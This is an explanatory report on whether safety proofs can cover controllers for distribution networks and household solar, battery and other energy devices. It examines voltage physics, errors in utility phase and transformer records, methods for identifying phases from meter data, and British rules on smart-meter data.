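# Guaranteed-safe control of distribution networks and household energy devices

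## What a distribution network is and what a safety guarantee would require

A distribution network is the part of an electricity system that carries power over the last few kilometres to homes and small businesses. It takes electricity from the high-voltage transmission system, lowers the voltage in steps and delivers it through branching wires. For most of the twentieth century, power flowed in one direction. Engineers sized the wires for the highest demand they expected and then largely left them alone. Households now own solar panels, batteries, electric cars and controllable heating, so power flows both ways, and software increasingly controls when these devices run.

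Software that switches thousands of devices at once can overload a cable or push the voltage in a street out of its permitted range. Some researchers therefore want controllers that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Such a proof is always about a model of the network, and distribution networks are hard to model because their operators have incomplete records, take measurements at few points and cannot predict what customers will do. It is an open question how much a proof can guarantee under those conditions.

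### From the substation to the street

Electricity leaves the transmission system at a substation, where a large transformer lowers the voltage, for instance from 110 kV to 20 kV. Several medium-voltage circuits, called feeders, start there and usually branch outward without forming loops. Smaller transformers along each feeder, in roadside cabinets or on poles, lower the voltage again. In Europe and Australia they lower it to 400 V, and a low-voltage cable then runs down the street with a short connection to each house. North American networks put the last transformer closer to the customer, so it typically serves only a few homes.

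The low-voltage cable has four conductors. Three are phases, whose voltages rise and fall a third of a cycle apart, and the fourth is the neutral, which carries current back. Most homes connect to one phase and the neutral, with 230 V between them. When the three phases carry equal currents, the return currents cancel and the neutral carries almost nothing. When the phase currents differ, the network is unbalanced, and the neutral current can exceed the current in the phases (Mhanna, Geth and colleagues, 2026, *Volt-VAr-Watt Optimization in Four-Wire Low-Voltage Networks*). The 400 V test feeder in *Least-Cost Overvoltage Control in PV-Rich Distribution Networks via Unbalanced Optimal Power Flow* (2026) is a typical case, with 20 single-phase homes, 16 of them with solar panels, spread unevenly over the three phases.

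The two most important physical limits are on voltage and current. Appliances need a voltage close to the one they were designed for, so regulations set an upper and a lower bound. Engineers usually write voltage in per unit (p.u.), the actual value divided by the nominal one. On a 230 V supply, bounds of 0.94 and 1.10 p.u. mean 216 V and 253 V. The limit on current is thermal. Each cable and transformer has a rated maximum current because current heats it, and heat ages its insulation.

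Network operators have traditionally kept voltage in range with equipment such as tap changers, which alter a transformer's voltage ratio. According to Mhanna and colleagues, operators adjust the taps near the low-voltage network only a few times a year. That was enough for slow seasonal changes in demand, but it is too infrequent to correct the rapid voltage changes that occur when a cloud passes over a street full of solar panels.

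### Household devices and the companies that coordinate them

A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small device on a distribution network that generates, stores or flexibly uses electricity. DERs have accumulated quickly in Australia, where more than 4.3 million households have installed rooftop solar (Clean Energy Council, *Clean Energy Australia Report 2026*, 2026). With a month left, 2026 was already the record year for new rooftop capacity, and the year's total could reach 4 GW (Vorrath, *Rooftop solar has officially had its biggest year ever*, 2026). Home batteries came later but have spread faster, and a federal subsidy programme that began in July 2025 passed 600,000 batteries in November 2026 (Vorrath, *Deniers and delayers*, 2026).

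The devices are spread unevenly, which national totals don't show. Around Springfield in Queensland, about 57% of houses had solar panels in January 2026, according to a presentation on Australian experience by Frederik Geth, an engineer at the University of Queensland (Geth, in *Dynamic operating envelopes*).

An aggregator is a company that coordinates customers' devices and sells their combined response. These devices form a virtual power plant (VPP), so called because together they can do some of the work of a power station. Most household devices are still outside such schemes. In the interconnected system of eastern and southern Australia, about 14% of consumer batteries are coordinated, according to the *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) from the system's operator, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). One of the statement's two reliability forecasts nevertheless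 assumes 5 GW of newly coordinated household resources, more than nine times the present level.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 37.5 GW of VPP capacity in North America in 2025, up from 33 GW a year earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). Residential customers supplied only 10.2% of the VPP capacity in wholesale markets, according to the American Public Power Association. Deals are getting larger. Google's October 2026 deal with the aggregator Voltus covers 1 GW, nearly 3% of the continent's existing total, according to Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026).

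### Why exporting power raises the voltage

Solar panels at the end of a street push the voltage up there. A short formula gives the approximate size of the rise between the substation end of a line and a home at the other end:

ΔV ≈ (RP + XQ) / V

V is the voltage at the home, and ΔV is how much it exceeds the voltage at the substation end. P is the active power the home sends into the network, which does useful work. Q is the reactive power it sends, which flows back and forth each cycle as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. P and Q are negative when the home consumes them, so the same formula gives the voltage drop on a winter evening. R is the resistance of the line, and X is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the magnetic field around the wires.

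The formula follows from Ohm's law. Taking the home's voltage as the reference direction, the current is (P − jQ)/V, where j marks a quarter-cycle shift. Multiplying by the line's impedance, R + jX, gives a voltage difference with two parts:

(RP + XQ)/V + j(XP − RQ)/V

The first part lies along the home's voltage and changes its magnitude. The second is at right angles to that voltage and mostly shifts its timing, so the approximation leaves it out. The exact two-node relation in Mešter (2026), *An Exact Componentwise Voltage-Monotonicity Threshold for Radial Distribution Networks*, gives the same result when the right-angle term is zero.

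Suppose a home exports 5 kW, the solar capacity that Geth gives as the usual Australian allowance per phase, and the path through the phase conductor and back through the neutral has a resistance of 0.4 ohms and a reactance of 0.1 ohms. The voltage rises by 0.4 × 5,000 / 230, or 8.7 V, which is 0.038 p.u. If the inverter (the device that connects the panels to the alternating-current network) absorbs 2,000 units of reactive power, it reduces this rise by only 0.9 V. On a line with a resistance of 0.04 ohms and a reactance of 0.4 ohms, the same active power would raise the voltage by only 0.9 V, and absorbing the same reactive power would lower it by 3.5 V.

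Low-voltage cables resemble the first line and transmission lines the second. A street cable has high resistance because its conductors are thin, and a weak magnetic field because they are packed side by side. Transmission conductors are thick and hang metres apart. *Optimal Sizing and Placement of Distributed Storage in Low Voltage Networks* (2015) treats a ratio of resistance to reactance above 2 as usual for low-voltage networks. For transmission lines, *Interdependence of Transmission Branch Parameters on the Voltage Levels* (2017) found that the inverse ratio, reactance to resistance, rises almost in proportion to voltage between 69 and 735 kV. Active power therefore has almost no effect on voltage in a transmission system but a strong effect in a distribution network, as *Voltage Regulation Algorithms for Multiphase Power Distribution Grids* (2015) points out. Transmission operators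 can correct voltage with reactive power without affecting energy sales, but a controller in a residential street may have to cut households' solar output.

Which phase a home is connected to matters as much as how much power it exports. Suppose six homes each export 5 kW through a shared stretch of cable whose phase conductors and neutral each have a resistance of 0.05 ohms. If all six are on one phase, the current for 30 kW flows out and back through a total of 0.1 ohms, and the voltage on that phase rises by 13 V. With two homes on each phase, the neutral currents cancel, each phase carries 10 kW through 0.05 ohms, and the rise is 2.2 V. These figures ignore reactance and the magnetic coupling between conductors. Because the rise differs by a factor of six, a model that has the homes on the wrong phases will miscalculate the voltage.

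### How distribution differs from transmission

Operators have run transmission systems with the help of detailed computer models for decades, which makes them the natural comparison.

| | Transmission | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | Typically thousands in a regional model | Millions; about 30 million in one data set that Geth describes |
| Balance between phases | Close to balanced, so one phase can stand for all three | Often unbalanced, so each phase and the neutral need their own equations |
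| Measurement | Typically every few seconds at most substations | Regular at the main substation; beyond it often only household meters, whose readings arrive late or in summary |
| Records | Relatively few lines, which engineers check against measurements | Maps and databases of varying age, some with homes on the wrong phase or transformer |
| Ownership of devices | Mostly companies that must meet technical connection rules | Mostly households, which buy, reset and replace devices as they like |

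Even one neighbourhood's network can be large enough to make computation difficult. A standard European low-voltage test network has only 55 points of demand but 907 nodes. *Voltage Unbalance-Aware AC Optimal Power Flow in Distribution Networks* (2026) uses a version reduced to 117 nodes because the full one can cause excessive run times and convergence problems in commercial solvers. Better methods are making larger networks easier to handle, and Mhanna and colleagues solved a real four-wire network with 539 nodes and 302 solar inverters.

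Many studies simplify the network model by treating the three phases as one, which Mhanna and colleagues consider unsuitable unless the imbalance between them is negligible. Another common simplification removes the neutral from the equations by assuming a perfect connection to earth. Mhanna and colleagues warn that this model may significantly underestimate voltage drops where the real connection is poor.

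Transmission models have errors too, but to a lesser degree, and measurements make them easier to find. PV Tech's *AEMO charts Australia's rooftop solar boom to 42.5GW by 2036* (2025), citing an AEMO plan, says Australian transmission network operators have reported protective relays operating wrongly and inverters supplying inconsistent current during faults. It also reports a call for better modelling. An engineer who has measurements every few seconds from both ends of a line will soon notice if its modelled resistance is badly wrong. On a street cable with no instruments, the same mistake can remain in a database for years.

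### World model, safety specification and verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account, for artificial intelligence, of a controller with a proof attached. Its first author worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme on similar lines that extends to household energy devices. Testers can look hard for a failure and still miss it, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose instead to equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts.

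- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure of.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification within the world model.

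Nobody needs to understand how the controller computes its outputs if the verifier can establish that they are safe in the model.

For a feeder the specification can be short. At every node, on every phase and at every moment, the voltage between phase and neutral must stay within its bounds, and in every conductor the current must stay below its rating:

V_min ≤ |V_phase − V_neutral| ≤ V_max, and |I| ≤ I_rated

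The second condition has to cover the neutral and the transformers as well as the phases. The specification is still modest, because it leaves out whether homes stay warm, whether cars have enough charge by morning and whether the same customers always bear the cuts.

The world model for a feeder is a power flow, the calculation of voltages and currents from the power entering and leaving each point. Its inputs are a list of cables with their resistance and reactance, the phase each home is on, the voltage at the substation, and a description of what homes and devices may do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that parts of a world model can differ in strength, so a designer can model equipment closely and describe people only by the range of things they might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in that range.

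Checking every combination of household behaviour is hard. If each of 20 homes can do anything between drawing 5 kW and exporting 5 kW, full draw and full export alone give about a million combinations. Many planning tools reduce the work by assuming that more export always raises voltage. Under that assumption, voltages are highest when every home exports fully and lowest when every home draws fully, so a few calculations cover everything in between.

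Mešter calculated when that assumption fails. On a single line with fixed reactive power, additional export raises the voltage only up to P = RV²/(R² + X²). Beyond that point, further export lowers the voltage because of the right-angle term that the simple formula leaves out. For the feeder sections of one test network, the threshold is around 100 MW, far above realistic export levels. For a substation transformer, whose resistance may be only about 1% of its reactance, it can be as low as 2.8 MW.

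Mešter simulated 770 operating conditions on a medium-voltage benchmark that includes such transformers and found a power-flow solution for 556. The assumption failed in 390 of those. It held in all 770 conditions on each of two feeders modelled from the downstream side of the substation, with the voltage there kept steady. The result is a theorem for one line with balanced phases, and its extension to whole feeders is a hypothesis with good evidence. Mešter also notes that linear network models have the assumption built in, so a verifier that uses one could never detect the failure.

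### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee for all modelled states is a proof that the specification holds in every situation the world model allows. In the 20-home example, it would cover every combination of imports and exports, including those nobody has simulated. Mešter's simulations of whole networks are tests and do not provide such a proof, however many conditions they cover.

A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper bound on the chance of a violation. Electricity regulation already uses probabilistic targets, such as Australia's reliability standard, which limits the expected shortfall to 0.002% of a region's annual energy demand. At that level, AEMO's simulations show some shortfall in about one year out of three. The target is weaker than a bound because it is an average over simulated years. It also concerns the supply of bulk power, so outages that start in the distribution network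 do not count towards it.

A conditional guarantee is a proof that a limit will hold if stated assumptions are true. For a feeder, it might state that every voltage and current stays within limits if every home is on its recorded phase, cable resistances are within 10% of their recorded values, the substation voltage stays between 1.00 and 1.02 p.u., and no home exports more than 5 kW. Proofs of the other kinds also hold only if the world model is right. Writing the conditions out lets somebody check them. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues call for monitors that test the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. An operator could easily do this for the substation voltage, but checking which phase a home is on requires a visit or good meter data.

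The effect of a doubtful assumption on a proof depends on how the assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-hour steps and an ε of one in 100,000, this lower bound is about 84% over a year. Errors in network records are different because a home recorded on the wrong phase is wrong in the model at every step. If one feeder in twenty has such an error, about 50 of every 1,000 feeders permanently lack the guarantee, and the operator does not know which.

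### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect that guarantees can extend to these networks. The physics has long been well understood, and most feeders have no loops. Geth also notes that today's computers can solve physical network models, auditors can inspect them, and an operator can defend them in court. Guarantees need not depend on predicting people's behavior, because limits at the meter or in the inverter can bound a home's effect on the network whatever its occupants want.

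The case against is that the equations are easier to get right than the facts about a particular network. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is insufficient for safety, which also depends on facts that nobody can deduce from physics. On a feeder, those facts include the length of each cable and the phase each house is connected to. Geth, whose slides set out both sides, says that operators have no single source of truth about their networks, that few of the Australian schemes for calculating export limits model the low-voltage wires explicitly, and that the compliance of inverter settings is "far from great". Even correctly set inverters are imprecise. In field tests that Mhanna and colleagues cite, they almost never followed their prescribed response curves exactly, but operated within a band of 7.5% either side of the target.

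The devices on a network also change quickly, so an Australian network model from March 2026 would have been out of date by May. In April, installers fitted at least 78,000 subsidised home batteries, about twice the earlier monthly average, because the subsidy was due to change on 1 May. The Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources* records that some crews worked through weekends and public holidays.

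Much of the disagreement is about what a proof may assume about people's behaviour. Geth's own house has an 80 A connection. If 20 such homes shared a cable and all drew their full current, each phase would carry about 530 A even with the homes spread evenly, and a cable rated at 300 A would overheat. Operators build the smaller cable because of load diversity, the fact that customers' devices do not all run at once. Load diversity depends on habits, and a shared price signal or controller can remove it. A proof that allows for everything the connections permit would therefore fail on an ordinary street. A successful proof needs either an assumption about behaviour, which may turn out false, or an enforced cap on each home, which limits what the household can use or export. Geth reports that Australian homes may face a fixed export cap of 1.5 kW or even zero where voltage is a problem, although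 much of the time the network has room for more.

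## Phase and transformer records: feeders checked in the United States

Any proof about a feeder relies on the utility's records of which transformer supplies each home and which phase the home is on. Several research groups have compared these records with smart-meter readings, and a few have sent people to look at the wires. Roughly 5% to 20% of the records were wrong on the American networks they examined.

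An American pole transformer usually draws power from one medium-voltage phase, so one wrong label can put all of its homes on the wrong phase in the records. On a European or Australian street cable, each home's phase can be recorded wrongly on its own.

### How often the records are wrong

*Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries* (Blakely, Reno and Feng, 2019) covers three feeders in the northeastern United States, each with about 1,000 customers. Two of the three researchers worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research lab. Smart meters had recorded each customer's average voltage every 15 minutes for 15 months. The researchers grouped customers whose voltages moved together, which suggests a shared phase, and compared the groups with the utility's phase labels.

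On the main feeder, 957 of 1,055 labels agreed with the grouping and 98, or about 9%, did not. On each of the other two feeders, about 18% disagreed. The utility had already spent time correcting the main feeder's records. The other two feeders also had equipment that adjusts voltage along the line, which makes grouping harder, so some of the disagreements there may be the algorithm's mistakes.

Nobody had visited the main feeder to establish the true phase labels, so the researchers used two indirect checks. A single-phase transformer can supply only one phase, so they counted a result as plausible if the algorithm put all of a transformer's customers on the same phase. For a subset of customers, they also used Google Street View images to see which of the three overhead wires the transformer was attached to. By convention, the middle wire is phase B. On one street, the utility had listed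 four transformers on phase A, but the images showed one on A, one on B and two on C, as the clustering had predicted.

Trees, underground cables and poor images prevented the visual check in many places. The researchers counted 92 of the 98 disagreements as errors in the records and left six unresolved. Their first check is fairly weak evidence, because homes on one transformer have similar voltages and would tend to fall into the same group even if the group had the wrong phase. The 9% is a good estimate, but it doesn't come from a field survey.

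In *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method*, Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022), from North Carolina State University and local utilities, used a year of readings from 3,961 meters on 13 feeders. The algorithm's results differed from 248 of the recorded phase labels, and the utility's field checks confirmed that 191 of these labels were wrong, or 4.8% of all labels. The other 57 were unconfirmed, so letting the algorithm overwrite the records could have introduced up to 57 new errors.

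Lee and colleagues report 98.6% accuracy, rising to 99.0% after a second round in which the algorithm and the records disagreed on only 40 meters. Accuracy on individual feeders ranged from 93.9% to 100%. These figures count a label as correct whenever the algorithm and the record agree, even if both are wrong.

Transformer records have similar problems. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for the Chicago area, found them when it began installing smart meters in 2012. According to T&D World's *ComEd Corrects Meter-Transformer Mismatches*, an initial estimate was that 193,000 meters, nearly 5% of the utility's customers, might be linked to a wrong or non-existent transformer in the records. ComEd corrected more than 130,000 pairings in the first year of a clean-up project. One method used power cuts. If a transformer lost power but a meter listed under it did not, the pairing was probably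 wrong.

The highest error rate comes from Texas, where Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with the utility Oncor on three feeders. Their paper, *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, puts the accuracy of Oncor's initial transformer and phase records at around 80%.

### How the errors arise

Many errors begin as clerical mistakes. ComEd kept customer data in one system and its map of transformers in another, with no direct link between them, and staff entered much of the data by hand. Mistakes accumulated for years because billing still works when the records list a meter under the wrong transformer.

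Other errors begin in the field. After a major storm, crews may make temporary reconnections that never get recorded properly. Li and colleagues report that inspectors at Oncor found meters listed under transformers miles away, or on the far side of a highway or river. Lee and colleagues note that a utility may also move a working meter from one transformer to another without updating the meter's record.

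Attempts to fill gaps in the records can add new errors. ComEd began its clean-up by finding the transformer nearest to each meter, but the nearest one may be across the street and supply other homes. The utility later added a scoring system based on the side of the street, the transformer's voltage and the pairings of neighbouring addresses.

Sometimes equipment is missing from the database. In *Identifying Common Errors in Distribution System Models*, Blakely, Reno and Peppanen found a transformer and a rooftop solar installation that the utility's model lacked. Relabelling customers cannot fix a model that lacks their transformer. On the same feeder, about 40 customers had meter readings but no matching map data.

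Even a correct phase record can go out of date overnight. *Distribution System Model Calibration for GMLC 3.3.3* (Reno and Blakely, 2023) describes an algorithm that detects phase changes as meter data arrives. In one utility's data, it found that ten customers had been switched together from phase A to phase C at 11 p.m. on 6 August 2016, probably because of maintenance. In tests on synthetic data, the method identified 40% of customers correctly within 8 days and 99% within 20, so a controller that relied on it could use an outdated phase label for weeks.

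### Identifying a phase from meter readings

Homes on the same phase share part of their path back to the substation. When a large load switches on along that path, the voltage dips for all of them. The usual method has five steps for finding these shared voltage changes.

1. Take each meter's voltage readings and subtract each reading from the next, which leaves the changes. Blakely and Reno, in *Identifying Errors in Service Transformer Connections*, do this after scaling every meter to the same average. Some methods skip the subtraction and use the scaled voltages.
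2. For each pair of meters, calculate the correlation of the two series, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when they rise and fall together.
3. Sort the meters into clusters with high correlations inside each cluster and lower ones between clusters.
4. Give each cluster the phase that most of its members have in the utility's records.
5. Repeat for many short periods, and assign each meter the phase it received most often.

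For two series x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation in the second step is

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

where the sums run over all time steps t. A toy example with five meters and four time steps shows how the method finds an error.

| Meter | Recorded phase | Successive voltage changes (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1, −2, +2, −1 |
| 2 | A | +2, −2, +1, −1 |
| 3 | B | +1, −2, +1, 0 |
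| 4 | B | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 5 | B | +1, +2, −1, −2 |

Meters 1, 2 and 3 correlate with one another at about 0.90, and meters 4 and 5 at 0.95. All correlations between the two groups are zero or negative. The first cluster therefore contains meters 1, 2 and 3, whose recorded phases are A, A and B. Most are A, so the method changes meter 3's recorded phase from B to A.

Real data shows a smaller difference between same-phase and different-phase meters because all three phases follow the substation's voltage. On one of the North Carolina feeders, meters on the same phase but different transformers had an average correlation only 0.06 higher than meters on different phases, even during quiet periods. Lee and colleagues favour periods when both homes use less than about 2 kW, because a home that draws more lowers the voltage on its own connecting wire, which hides the voltage changes it shares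 with its neighbours.

Blakely, Reno and Feng used spectral clustering for the third step. This technique treats the correlations as links of varying strength and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from them to place strongly linked customers close together, then divides the customers into groups. They repeated the clustering for 121 four-day periods, leaving out customers with missing readings each time. This let them use the whole data set although about 8% of it was missing.

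The fourth step depends on the records it is meant to correct. Reno and Blakely state that it needs more than half of the existing labels to be right. That is a modest requirement for a whole feeder, but a small cluster in a badly recorded area could fail it, and the algorithm would then assign the wrong phase to every member of the cluster.

### What a wrong label does to a voltage calculation

In the earlier example, a home exporting 5 kW at 230 V (21.7 A) through a total of 0.4 ohms raised its own voltage by about 8.7 V. Suppose this home is on phase A of a European or Australian street cable, with 0.2 ohms in the phase conductor and 0.2 ohms in the neutral. Half of the rise then occurs in the neutral, shifting the neutral's voltage at the home by 4.3 V.

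Neighbours on phases B and C use the same neutral. Their voltages are 120 degrees away from phase A's, so the shift changes them by 4.3 × cos 120°, a fall of about 2.2 V. This calculation ignores reactance, magnetic coupling between the conductors and any connection from the neutral to earth near the home.

If the database lists this home on phase B, the model predicts that the home's export will lower the voltage on phase A by 2.2 V, when the export actually raises it by 8.7 V. If the neighbours on phase A are already at 246 V and the upper limit is 253 V, the model predicts a safe 243.8 V, but the true voltage is 254.7 V.

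A wrong phase label can also cause a controller to worsen the problem it is meant to fix. Suppose the voltage on phase A is too high, and the controller cuts exports from a home that is recorded on phase A but is actually on phase B. Those exports were lowering the voltage on phase A by 2.2 V, so cutting them raises it further. The same errors carry over into any export limit that an operator calculates from its network model.

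### Where identification fails

Mohammadi, Bui and Su (2025), in *A Novel Topology Recovery Method for Low Voltage Distribution Networks*, identified every line in four simulated networks of 11 to 25 nodes, but they assumed that all lines had the same known resistance. Studies with more realistic conditions have found identification to be unreliable in several situations.

Solar panels can make it harder to identify which phase a home is on, because panels on all phases respond to the same sun and make the voltages rise together. Liu, Timmerman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A data-driven approach for topology correction in low voltage distribution networks*, using consumption data from Dutch smart meters and simulated voltages. On a long, branching feeder with several homes at each connection point, phase identification was 100% accurate in winter and 72% accurate in summer. Using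 only readings from times of low solar output raised the summer figure to 98%.

On a shorter feeder with few branches, however, the same filter lowered summer accuracy from 88–90% to 72–79%. These results contradict the paper's claim that accuracy consistently exceeds 95% after filtering. Liu and colleagues also warn that heat pumps may make winter voltages more alike, so the good winter results may not last.

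It is also hard to tell which cable serves a customer when several cables leave one transformer and run under the same street. In simulated networks with customers on all three phases and two or three cables, clustering without existing records assigned 24% to 67% of customers to the right cable, which is often no better than guessing. When existing records gave the cable for half of the customers, comparing the others with them gave 82% to 99% accuracy.

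Three-phase customers need separate treatment because they have three voltages, which an algorithm can match to the phases in six possible orders. Utility records don't always identify these customers. Blakely, Reno and Peppanen found that a utility had listed a building next to a substation as single-phase, although the customers with voltages most similar to the building's were on different phases. They concluded that the building was probably a three-phase customer.

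Missing meter readings also reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried to infer the positions of the switches that decide which transformer feeds a cable. They were right 90% to 99% of the time with readings from all 49 customers on each cable, but only 54% to 69% of the time with two meters per cable. Readings can be missing because communications fail, or because privacy rules limit what an operator may collect, as in Great Britain.

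Voltage regulators raise or lower the voltage partway along a feeder, so meters beyond them no longer follow the substation's voltage. Reno and Blakely describe the correlations between these meters and the substation as unusable. They used extra sensors on the medium-voltage line instead. On a feeder with about 800 customers, this method flagged six labels with high confidence, and the utility confirmed in the field that all six were wrong. Its flags on three more feeders also proved correct. The utility checked the customers the method had flagged, so these results don't show how many errors the method missed.

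Hoogsteyn, Vanin and colleagues (2022) report in *Low Voltage Customer Phase Identification Methods Based on Smart Meter Data* that voltage varies little close to the transformer, so voltage-based methods do worse there and on short feeders. They also point out that most low-voltage cables are underground and have no colour coding, which makes a visual check like the one in the Sandia study impossible.

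In dense cities, even identifying which transformer serves a customer is hard. Li, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference*, found that the voltages of customers on neighbouring transformers could correlate above 0.95, so voltage alone could not separate them. Their method also uses each home's location, and it reconsiders only suspicious pairings of home and transformer. One home, for example, was recorded on a transformer five times as far away as the nearest one. The method was more than 95% accurate on three feeders.

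The method has two weaknesses as the basis for a safety proof. First, its results can depend on how many candidate transformers it considers for a suspicious home. In Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, two and three candidates gave the same results in all four test areas, but four candidates changed the results in three of them. Second, the method rejects pairings that would overload a transformer. At one transformer, the recorded homes had a combined peak of 11.3 kW against a limit of 8 kW, so the algorithm changed the pairing. This is a sensible way to find clerical errors, but some transformers really are overloaded, so a proof that uses the corrected records would partly assume what it is supposed to establish.

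### Whether a controller can tolerate wrong labels

A guarantee for a street requires every label that affects it to be right. Even if each label has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a street of 20 homes has only an 82% chance of having no errors. At 95% accuracy, that chance falls to 36%.

Real errors cluster. On the main Sandia feeder, 15 customers on four neighbouring transformers appeared to share the same wrong label. Clustering leaves more streets free of errors than independent errors would, but a street that has one error is likely to have many. An average accuracy cannot support a promise to each customer, but it could support a probabilistic guarantee for a street if it came from field checks of randomly chosen customers on similar feeders.

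The alternative is to prove that the controller is safe under every plausible set of labels. Twenty homes on three phases can be labeled in about 3.5 billion ways. If at most two labels are wrong, only 801 sets remain: the recorded one, 40 with one error and 760 with two. A computer can check all 801, but for each one it must also cover everything the households might do.

The harder problem is how cautious the controller has to be. In the earlier example, six homes share a stretch of cable, and here we assume the voltage can safely rise by 4 V.

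| What the operator knows | Largest possible rise if each home exports 5 kW | Equal export limit that keeps the rise within 4 V |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, with two homes on each phase | 2.2 V | At least 5 kW |
| Four of the six labels | 7.6 V | 2.6 kW |
| None of the labels | 13.0 V | 1.5 kW |

In the middle row, the worst case has both doubtful homes on a phase that already has two others. The controller must allow for this case even if the records are correct. It could instead block exports from the two doubtful homes and let the other four export 5 kW each, which keeps the rise to 3.3 V. The street would then export 20 kW rather than about 16 kW, but two households would lose all their export income because of the utility's poor records.

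This approach works only if the true labels are among those the verifier checks, so the set must allow for unrecorded transformers and for customers whom a crew has recently moved to a different connection. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper gives each connection a reliability score, based on how much better it fits the data than the alternatives, so that a utility can send crews only to doubtful homes. The score is useful for ranking connections, but it isn't the probability that a connection is right. In one of the 2025 test cases, moving a home to a different transformer raised the score only from 0.489 to 0.511, which gives little reason to prefer the new connection.

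More measurements would reduce the dependence on phase labels. Reno and Blakely report that state estimation, which adjusts a network model to fit measurements, gave better voltage estimates than an ordinary power flow when some labels were wrong. A controller that uses such estimates is more likely to detect a voltage that is too high, but correcting it still requires knowing which homes are on the affected phase.

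## Smart-meter data in Great Britain: what network operators may see, and when

An operator can use smart-meter readings to correct its records and find overloaded cables, but only if the law allows it to hold them. In Great Britain, operators can obtain half-hourly consumption readings from homes under conditions set by the energy regulator, Ofgem. They then keep mostly totals for groups of homes, and these totals may be days or weeks old. They help engineers plan a network, but a controller cannot use them to determine the present voltage at each home.

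### What the meter records and how the data travels

A British smart meter records how much electricity a home uses in each half hour and stores at least thirteen months of readings. It also measures voltage, normally as a 30-minute average, and can send an alert when the supply fails or the voltage crosses a set threshold.

A communications hub, usually on top of the meter, connects the meter to a secure national network. The Data Communications Company (DCC), which Ofgem regulates, runs this network and links meters to suppliers, network operators and energy service companies, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) explains in its *Smart metering policy framework post 2025*. The DCC does not store the consumption data.

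National Grid runs distribution networks for 7.8 million customers in the Midlands, south-west England and south Wales. It collects smart-meter readings on a schedule, according to its *Smart Meter Data Privacy Plan* (2024). The company originally planned to combine the readings once a month, but changed this in 2022 so that it could combine them more often. A 2021 revision of the plan allowed one to two days for this step alone. Alerts arrive sooner, but they show only that something has already gone wrong.

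Averaging also hides short peaks. A 3 kW kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.15 kWh, which appears as 0.3 kW in a half-hour average. If the wire to the home has 0.4 ohms of resistance out and back, as in the earlier examples, the kettle lowers the home's voltage by 5.2 V while it runs, but lowers the half-hour average by only 0.5 V. If the voltage is otherwise 220 V, it drops to 214.8 V, below the British minimum of 216.2 V, but the meter records an acceptable average of 219.5 V.

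The average understates heating too, because heat depends on the square of the current. A wire carrying only the kettle's current would give off ten times as much heat as the half-hour average implies. The error is smaller on a shared cable, where the peaks of different homes partly even out.

### Consent, privacy plans and aggregation

Suppliers and network operators follow different rules. In 2018, suppliers needed a household's opt-in consent to collect half-hourly readings, according to Ofgem's *Data protection impact assessment* (2018). Customers of ScottishPower can choose half-hourly, daily or monthly readings for billing, as the supplier explains in *How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?*

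A network operator does not need each household's consent to access smart-meter data if Ofgem has approved its data privacy plan. The plan must show how the operator will anonymise readings that cover less than a month, according to Ofgem's *Open letter on DNOs’ privacy plans for access to smart meter data*. Under the legal test given in Ofgem's *Approval letter for SPEN data privacy plan* (2020), operators must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the data stop being "capable of being associated with a Domestic Customer at relevant premises". The restriction does not cover monthly totals, so National Grid keeps one for every meter.

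National Grid anonymises half-hourly data in four steps:

1. It receives each meter's readings in identifiable form.
2. It removes the identifying details and deletes the original copy.
3. It adds together the readings of at least three meters on the same feeder, section of feeder or substation, or in another group.
4. It deletes the individual readings and keeps the totals for five years.

Since 2023, Ofgem has also required operators to publish aggregated data. National Grid publishes half-hourly totals for feeders and substations with at least five smart meters.

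A third of National Grid's low-voltage feeders serve one or two customers and so cannot reach the minimum of three that these rules require, although they account for only 1.9% of customers. National Grid concedes that it cannot fully anonymise data about the roughly 1% of customers who are alone on a feeder, so it treats all its unpublished half-hourly data as personal.

On larger feeders, a total doesn't show where the load is. Six homes drawing 5 kW each add up to 30 kW whichever phases they are on. But on the shared cable in the earlier example, the voltage would change about six times as much if all six were on one phase as it would if they were spread evenly across the three. National Grid's plan would allow a separate total for each phase, provided each total covered at least three meters, but the company would first have to know which phase each home is on.

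The arrangements for sharing data may change. In April 2026, DESNZ and Ofgem (2026) advised companies to consider pausing work on new stores of smart-meter data while the government compared designs. Ofgem has since consulted on licence changes that would establish a *Smart Data Repository*.

### Coverage and half-hourly settlement

At the end of June 2026, 75% of British homes had a smart electricity meter, according to DESNZ's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). In 71% of homes, the meter was in smart mode, meaning it communicated remotely with the supplier. At that rate, a street of 20 homes would have about six without a communicating meter. If those homes were randomly distributed, only about one such street in a thousand would have a communicating meter in every home.

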